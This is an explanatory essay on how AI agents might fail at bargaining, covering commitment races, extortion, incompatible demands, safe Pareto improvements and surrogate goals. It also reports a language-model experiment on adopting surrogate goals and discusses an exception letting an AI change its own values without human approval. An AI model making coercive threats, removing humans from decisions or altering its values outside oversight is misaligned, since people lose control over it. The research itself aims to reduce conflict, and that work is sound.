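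Clifton gives this as an example of how partial progress on commitment could make things worse, and he reports that some of CLR's internal game-theoretic modelling supports it. The arithmetic above shows how it could happen, but not how likely it is, which depends on how quickly targets become more willing to give in.

Even the ability to keep promises can help an extortionist. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Victims have more reason to pay if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the data. The report also warns that AI-controlled weapons could make coercion more frequent by allowing credible threats with complicated conditions.

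Such a threat may be credible only to the extent that no human can stop it, which gives threateners a reason to remove humans from the decision. The Soviet Union similarly built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", during the Cold War, an automated system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Its makers intended it as a deterrent, but once triggered it would have left little chance to call off the launch.

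*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends keeping humans in the loop where the stakes are high, but this may not be enough. In 2003 an automated American missile-defence system in Iraq shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. The paper also suggests giving AI agents unique identifiers so that they can build reputations, which would let others trust them without commitment devices. An agent could still become known for carrying out threats, but it would have to accept the losses from doing so and escape later punishment.

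### Incompatible commitments

When both sides can bind themselves, the danger is that they commit to incompatible demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni's plan for CLR's work on making failed bargaining less harmful, gives the example of two AIs that want the same resource. Each can build a successor that will demand 60% of it whatever happens, but needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may commit before either sees the other's demand, and together they would then be demanding 120% of the resource.

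This conflict could happen even if each AI knew exactly how strong the other was and could keep any promise it made. Clifton therefore adds miscoordination to Fearon's list of causes, with incompatible commitments as the central example. Fearon assumes that the parties will find a peaceful equilibrium if there is one. Clifton assumes only that each agent does what seems best given its beliefs, which may be wrong about what the other will do.

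Powell mentions Fearon's related suggestion that states might settle into an equilibrium with fighting even though a peaceful one exists. He considers this a weak explanation unless a theory can show why states would end up in the equilibrium with fighting. Clifton's case largely avoids the objection because the two AIs are not in equilibrium. Each would have chosen a different demand if it had known the other's.

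The game of Chicken shows how reasonable agents can get into this position. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 10. Suppose one driver thinks the other will drive on with probability d. Swerving has an expected payoff of −d, and driving on has an expected payoff of (1 − d) − 10d, or 1 − 11d. Driving on is therefore better when d is below 10%. If both drivers put the chance at 5%, both will drive on and crash, even though each made the best choice given their beliefs.

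A driver who can see that the other driver has thrown out the steering wheel will swerve, since losing 1 is better than losing 10. Both drivers therefore want to throw out theirs first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that AI agents could face the same pressure and bind themselves before thinking carefully about the consequences. In his example, two AIs each commit early to punishing anyone who bullies them. Their standards for a fair demand differ slightly, so when they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully and their commitments lock them into war.

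Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents who foresee this might not wait, because each gains individually by committing before the others do, although all would benefit collectively from waiting. Humans rarely make such disastrous commitments, but he suggests that AIs might be more prone to them, since an AI could bind itself simply by changing its code and might worry less about its reputation or about retaliation. He is not certain that the problem is large. An early commitment helps an agent only if others learn of it before they bind themselves, though they may learn of it years after it was made. Clifton points out that transparency has two opposite effects. A country that watches its rival closely may catch it building a doomsday device, but the rival has more reason to build one if others can see it.

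The problem also remains in program games, because Tennenholtz's theorem allows many different agreements and the players still have to choose the same one. If two developers each write a program that accepts no less than 60% for its own side, each program will treat the other as cheating and punish it.

Conditional commitments, whose terms depend on what the other party has committed to, offer a partial answer. An agent could threaten its counterpart only if the counterpart rejects a particular split. If both agents calculate that split the same way, their commitments will be compatible. But Clifton acknowledges that this fails if they use different standards of fairness or estimate the payoffs slightly differently. He also suggests a hierarchy, in which agents whose first commitments clash move to a second bargaining procedure, then a third if necessary.

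DiGiovanni explains why agents might refuse to make their demands conditional. Suppose one AI will demand 60% unless it finds that the other has locked in an incompatible demand. The other can exploit this by locking in a high demand. Foreseeing this, the first AI may prefer to commit unconditionally, and the second can reason the same way.

No one seems to have a complete solution. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, originally argued that an agent could resist pressure from others by not simulating them until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thinks the proposal might at least prevent a small overlap between two agents' demands from escalating into disaster.

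## Surrogate goals and other ways to make failed bargaining less costly

Nobody has shown how to rule out incompatible commitments, so some researchers have looked for ways to reduce the damage when bargaining fails. Their main proposal is the safe Pareto improvement (SPI). In economics, a Pareto improvement is a change that helps somebody and hurts nobody. An SPI is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, and it is "safe" because this holds whatever their original strategies were.

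### Why an SPI needs no agreement on a fair split

Two drivers in a game of Chicken could agree to toss a coin over who swerves. But if each expects the other to swerve anyway, each expects to win outright, and the coin toss looks like a loss to both. Even a driver who privately expects to lose has a reason to claim otherwise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, get around this by changing the payoffs without changing the contest. In their version of Chicken, the payoffs to the two drivers are as follows:

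| Choices | Original game | With the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Both drive on | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first driver swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Only the second driver swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The drivers sign a binding agreement beforehand. Each then writes "drive on" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and the agreement determines what they actually do. If both write "drive on", a random draw makes them crash 5 times in 12 and swerve otherwise, for an average payoff of −2 each. The gains in the other rows come from the second driver conceding outright, which that driver would never choose alone. Conceding gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing, but under the agreement the first driver gives part of the 8 back.

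Every payoff in the new game is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers' incentives are the same as before. In both games, driving on is better if the probability that the other driver will drive on is below one in six. A driver who would have driven on in the original game should therefore write "drive on" in the new one. Both drivers can accept the agreement even if they disagree about who would have won, because each row is at least as good for each of them as it was before. The argument depends on people playing two games with the same structure in the same way.

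SPIs of this kind do not exist in every game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in randomly generated games, SPIs were considerably more common with side payments than with earlier methods. If the players can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the game's outcome, an SPI exists in essentially every game where their interests are not completely opposed.

### Surrogate goals

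The idea of surrogate goals originated in work on threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR) *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work at CLR in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post the following year. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the broader concept of safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) in 2022.

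A surrogate goal is a goal added to an agent to draw threats away from what its principal values. Violating the surrogate goal does the principal no harm. Suppose Bob's AI agent cares as much about stopping a rival from burning $100 of its own money as about stopping it from spending $100 on advertisements attacking Bob. The rival can threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses the rival's demand and the rival carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

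Clifton adds this option to his extortion game and makes the surrogate slightly cheaper to threaten:

| Outcome | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives in to either threat | −5 | 5 |
| Target refuses and the threatener carries out the original threat | −10 | −2 |
| Target refuses and the threatener carries out the surrogate threat | 0 | −1.9 |

The zero is what the surrogate threat costs the principal. The agent representing the principal treats it as a loss of 10, so it gives in exactly as often as it would have to the original threat. If it gives in with probability r, the original threat is worth 7r − 2 to the threatener, and the surrogate threat is worth

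5r − 1.9(1 − r) = 6.9r − 1.9

The surrogate threat is worth 0.1(1 − r) more to the threatener, who therefore prefers it unless the agent always gives in. At r = 30%, switching to the surrogate threat raises the threatener's average gain from 0.10 to 0.17 and cuts the target's average loss from 8.5 to 1.5.

The surrogate goal reduces what the threatener loses by carrying out a threat, so it also makes threats slightly more tempting. The original threat benefits the threatener on average when r, the chance that the target gives in, is above about 28.6%, while the surrogate threat does so above about 27.5%. A target that gives in 28% of the time would face no threats without the surrogate goal, but with it loses 1.4 on average to each threat. The surrogate goal is therefore only approximately an SPI, though the range in which it backfires is narrow.

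That range could widen if agents kept adding surrogate goals. Clifton points out that an agent might adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first, then a third, with the threatener losing slightly less each time. If each new goal reduced the threatener's loss by 0.1, ten rounds would halve it to 1, and threats would be worthwhile once one target in six gave in.

An agent could instead commit to never giving in, but this would hurt the threatener, which might already have committed to going ahead with the threat. Buying the threatener off would require working out how much the threat was worth to it. A surrogate goal avoids both problems because it leaves the threatener's prospects almost unchanged.

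The threatener must believe that the agent has the surrogate goal. If it suspects that the agent is only pretending to care about burned money, it will go back to threatening what the principal values. Clifton expects convincing the threatener to be difficult because advanced AI systems are unlikely to have goals that others can easily read off. He suggests zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing anything else. An agent might use one to prove that it has the goal while hiding how it will respond to a given threat. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies SPIs built from promises that others can check by watching the game, such as a promise not to take certain actions. That would reduce the need to inspect an agent's internals, although somebody would still have to ensure that breaking the promise leaves the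 agent worse off.

### An experiment with language models

Even if threateners are willing to believe that an agent has a surrogate goal, the agent has to treat surrogate threats and ordinary threats alike. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could do this, with burning money as the surrogate threat. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner's business unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn as much money as spreading the rumours would have cost.

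The researchers first had to get the models to respond sensibly to threats. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the test trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers wrote longer prompts to correct both problems, so the baseline in the experiment is partly a result of those prompts.

They compared four methods:

- **Simple prompt:** The model reads an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt one.
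- **Fine-tuning:** Further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- **Three steps:** One prompt asks the model whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat. If it does, a second asks the model to translate it into the ordinary threat, and a third asks for a response to the translation.
- **Three steps with a trained translator:** This is the same procedure, with a model fine-tuned for the translation.

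The three prompts are separate conversations, so the model making the final decision is never shown the surrogate threat. If it were, it might give in less often because refusing would not harm the user, whereas the method is meant to leave its response to threats unchanged.

The researchers used 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat under each method. A method's score is the squared difference between this rate and the rate at which the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary threat, averaged over the scenarios. A perfect match scores zero, and a score of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points.

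They also checked for side effects. An agent with this surrogate goal should not, for example, start campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. The researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, and measured how much each method changed the model's choices.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in scenarios without threats |
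|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Much worse | Slightly over 5% |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Much worse | Over 10% |

Training the translator made little difference to the overall results. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged and had little or no effect on tests of general ability. The simple prompt did worse on both counts for some models. For example, Claude 3 Opus scored much lower on some ability tests, mostly because it refused more questions. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because of its small side effects, but it worked poorly with GPT-3.5, which refused so many translations that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results.

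The larger the discount offered to the threatener, the less closely the agent's responses to surrogate and ordinary threats need to match. Suppose an agent in Clifton's game gives in to half of all ordinary threats, which makes each worth 1.5 to the threatener. If a surrogate threat costs the threatener 1.9 to carry out, it is worth more than an ordinary one only if the agent gives in to over 49.3% of surrogate threats. An agent that gave in to surrogate threats 3 percentage points less often than to ordinary ones would therefore deflect no threats. Lowering the threatener's cost to 1.6 would make up for that error, but threats would then be worth making once about 24% of targets gave in. DiGiovanni allows for such a discount to compensate the threatener for the risk that the agent won't respond to the surrogate threat as promised.

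Both threats in each pair cost the same in the experiment, so a threatener would have been indifferent between them even if the agent had responded to both identically. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent a little less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but this could cause harm if a threatener failed to notice the surrogate goal and made an ordinary threat anyway.

The researchers tested only the target's responses, not whether threateners would switch. They used models from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, now several generations old, and fine-tuned in April 2024. Newer models may follow the simple prompt better. A harder problem is that the models could only give in or refuse. A real business facing hostile advertisements might respond with its own, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

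### Simulated conflict and renegotiation

A surrogate goal addresses threats made by one side against another. When two sides have made incompatible demands, they could use simulated conflict. They bargain exactly as they would without it, but if the talks fail, they honour the result of a simulated war rather than fighting a real one. The simulation works like Powell's lottery, except that the parties turn to it only after their demands have clashed. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as an imperfect historical precedent. As with the lottery, something has to hold the loser to the result.

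The fallback can itself be a conflict, but a less destructive one. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They could keep these demands but agree that, if talks fail, each will try to seize control without using a doomsday device.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes programs that could carry out such an agreement. Each contains a default program, which sets its demands, and a rule for improving on bad outcomes. When two of these programs interact, they compute the outcome their defaults would produce. If both rules give the same improvement on that outcome, the programs carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

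### Would each side agree?

An SPI benefits everyone if everyone adopts it, but each agent still has to want to adopt it. DiGiovanni and colleagues study this problem in a game where two AI assistants try to schedule a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing. Each assistant might insist on its own principal's favourite because it expects the other to yield. An SPI could have them meet in slot 3 whenever they would otherwise choose different slots.

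But the principals might want different SPIs. The first would like clashes to end in slot 1, and the second in slot 2. If their programs specify different fallbacks, neither takes effect, and the principals are back to the original bargaining problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues give a partial answer. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would help one side without hurting the other. Under their assumptions, each player is always willing to renegotiate at least to the point where it gets the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling game, that payoff is 1 for each principal, which slot 3 provides. A principal would also get 1 by conceding completely, so offering this fallback doesn't make refusing more profitable than conceding.

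This guarantee is most useful when conflict is worse than surrender. In the earlier game of Chicken, it would limit each driver's loss to 1 instead of 10. It adds nothing in Fearon's model, because each state's worst efficient outcome is to receive none of the territory, and both states would rather fight than accept that. The theorem therefore doesn't show that A and B would agree to replace their war with a simulated one. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that players can fail to do better than the guaranteed minimum, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

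Making failure less harmful may also encourage agents to demand more. In the scheduling game without a fallback, an assistant that insists on its favourite slot risks getting nothing. With slot 3 as the fallback, insisting brings a payoff of 3 if the other assistant yields and 1 if it doesn't, while yielding never brings more than 1. An assistant that considers the fallback when setting its demand will therefore always insist. If both insist, each principal gets 1, although without the SPI one assistant might have yielded and let the other's principal get 3.

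The proposed answer is participation independence, which requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not its counterpart joins the SPI. The counterpart then has no reason to stay out, since doing so would not get it a milder demand.

Participation independence doesn't completely remove the incentive to demand more. An agent might demand 60% whether or not its counterpart joins, but only because it expected the counterpart to join. If it had known the counterpart wouldn't, it would have demanded 50%. A stricter condition, which DiGiovanni calls foreknowledge independence, rules this out. Some researchers consider it important, partly because it keeps an SPI from making conflict more likely with agents that don't use one. DiGiovanni finds the case for requiring it less clear and leaves the question open.

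The 2024 results also depend on idealised assumptions, several of which CLR's 2026 agenda still questions:

- **Simultaneous commitment:** The players choose their programs independently, so nobody can influence another's choice by committing first. Unpublished work at CLR suggests that the main argument survives without this assumption, but DiGiovanni wants to check it more carefully.
- **No punishment for renegotiating:** Each player is certain that a counterpart who refuses an SPI won't treat it worse for being willing to use one. But a counterpart might rely on crude information, such as whether an agent uses SPIs at all, and make higher demands of those that do. One of the 2024 algorithms also offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. DiGiovanni thinks that making the offer conditional would fix this but has yet to confirm it formally.
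- **Verifiable counterfactuals:** Each player can check how the other's program would have responded to a different program. Surrogate goals might need less than this, because a counterpart may only have to verify that the agent's goals have changed.

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni has since proposed a broader framework in which agents can commit in stages, learn about each other as they go and develop new ways to bind themselves, such as fine-tuning a successor to have a surrogate goal. The model still assumes that commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information. DiGiovanni has left its main implications for later work.

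Oesterheld raises a separate objection. An SPI may be better than an agent's default strategy, but the agent could have other options that are better than both. In that case, showing that everyone gains relative to the default would not show that anyone would choose the SPI. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to address this problem by defining an SPI as an improvement on every strategy in a given set, so that no default has a special status.

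### How early decisions could rule SPIs out

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default, since an AI capable of causing a catastrophe would probably also see the benefit of avoiding one. But less capable AIs, or the people directing them, might remove the option first. For example, an early AI could bind its successors to crude demands that allow no fallback.

A reasonable safety rule could have the same effect. Suppose developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human, and thinks it would add very little risk of misalignment. That seems optimistic, because developers would have to make sure an AI could not use the exception to justify other changes to its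 values.

The order of decisions may also matter. An agent that already has a surrogate goal cares about threats against it, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate, but an agent that sets its demands first, knowing it will adopt a surrogate goal later, has no such reason. Counterparts who expect inflated demands may then refuse to cooperate. If so, developers would need to introduce surrogate goals before their AIs made any other bargaining commitments.

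The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) plans to test whether models endorse commitments that would rule out SPIs, overlook SPIs where they would clearly help, or make plain mistakes in reasoning about them. It is looking for unambiguous errors because broader attempts to change how models bargain could have harmful side effects. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* mentions a brief report on initial tests of models' willingness to make commitments that would rule out SPIs, and a benchmark under construction. It describes very limited staff capacity as the bottleneck. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, sets out a workflow for further tests and a rough standard for what counts as unambiguously bad.

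The evidence in CLR's agenda is anecdotal. DiGiovanni reports that the models available in April 2026 were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with substantial context, though they helped with some tasks. DiGiovanni expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts and is unsure how much these failures would reveal about future systems.
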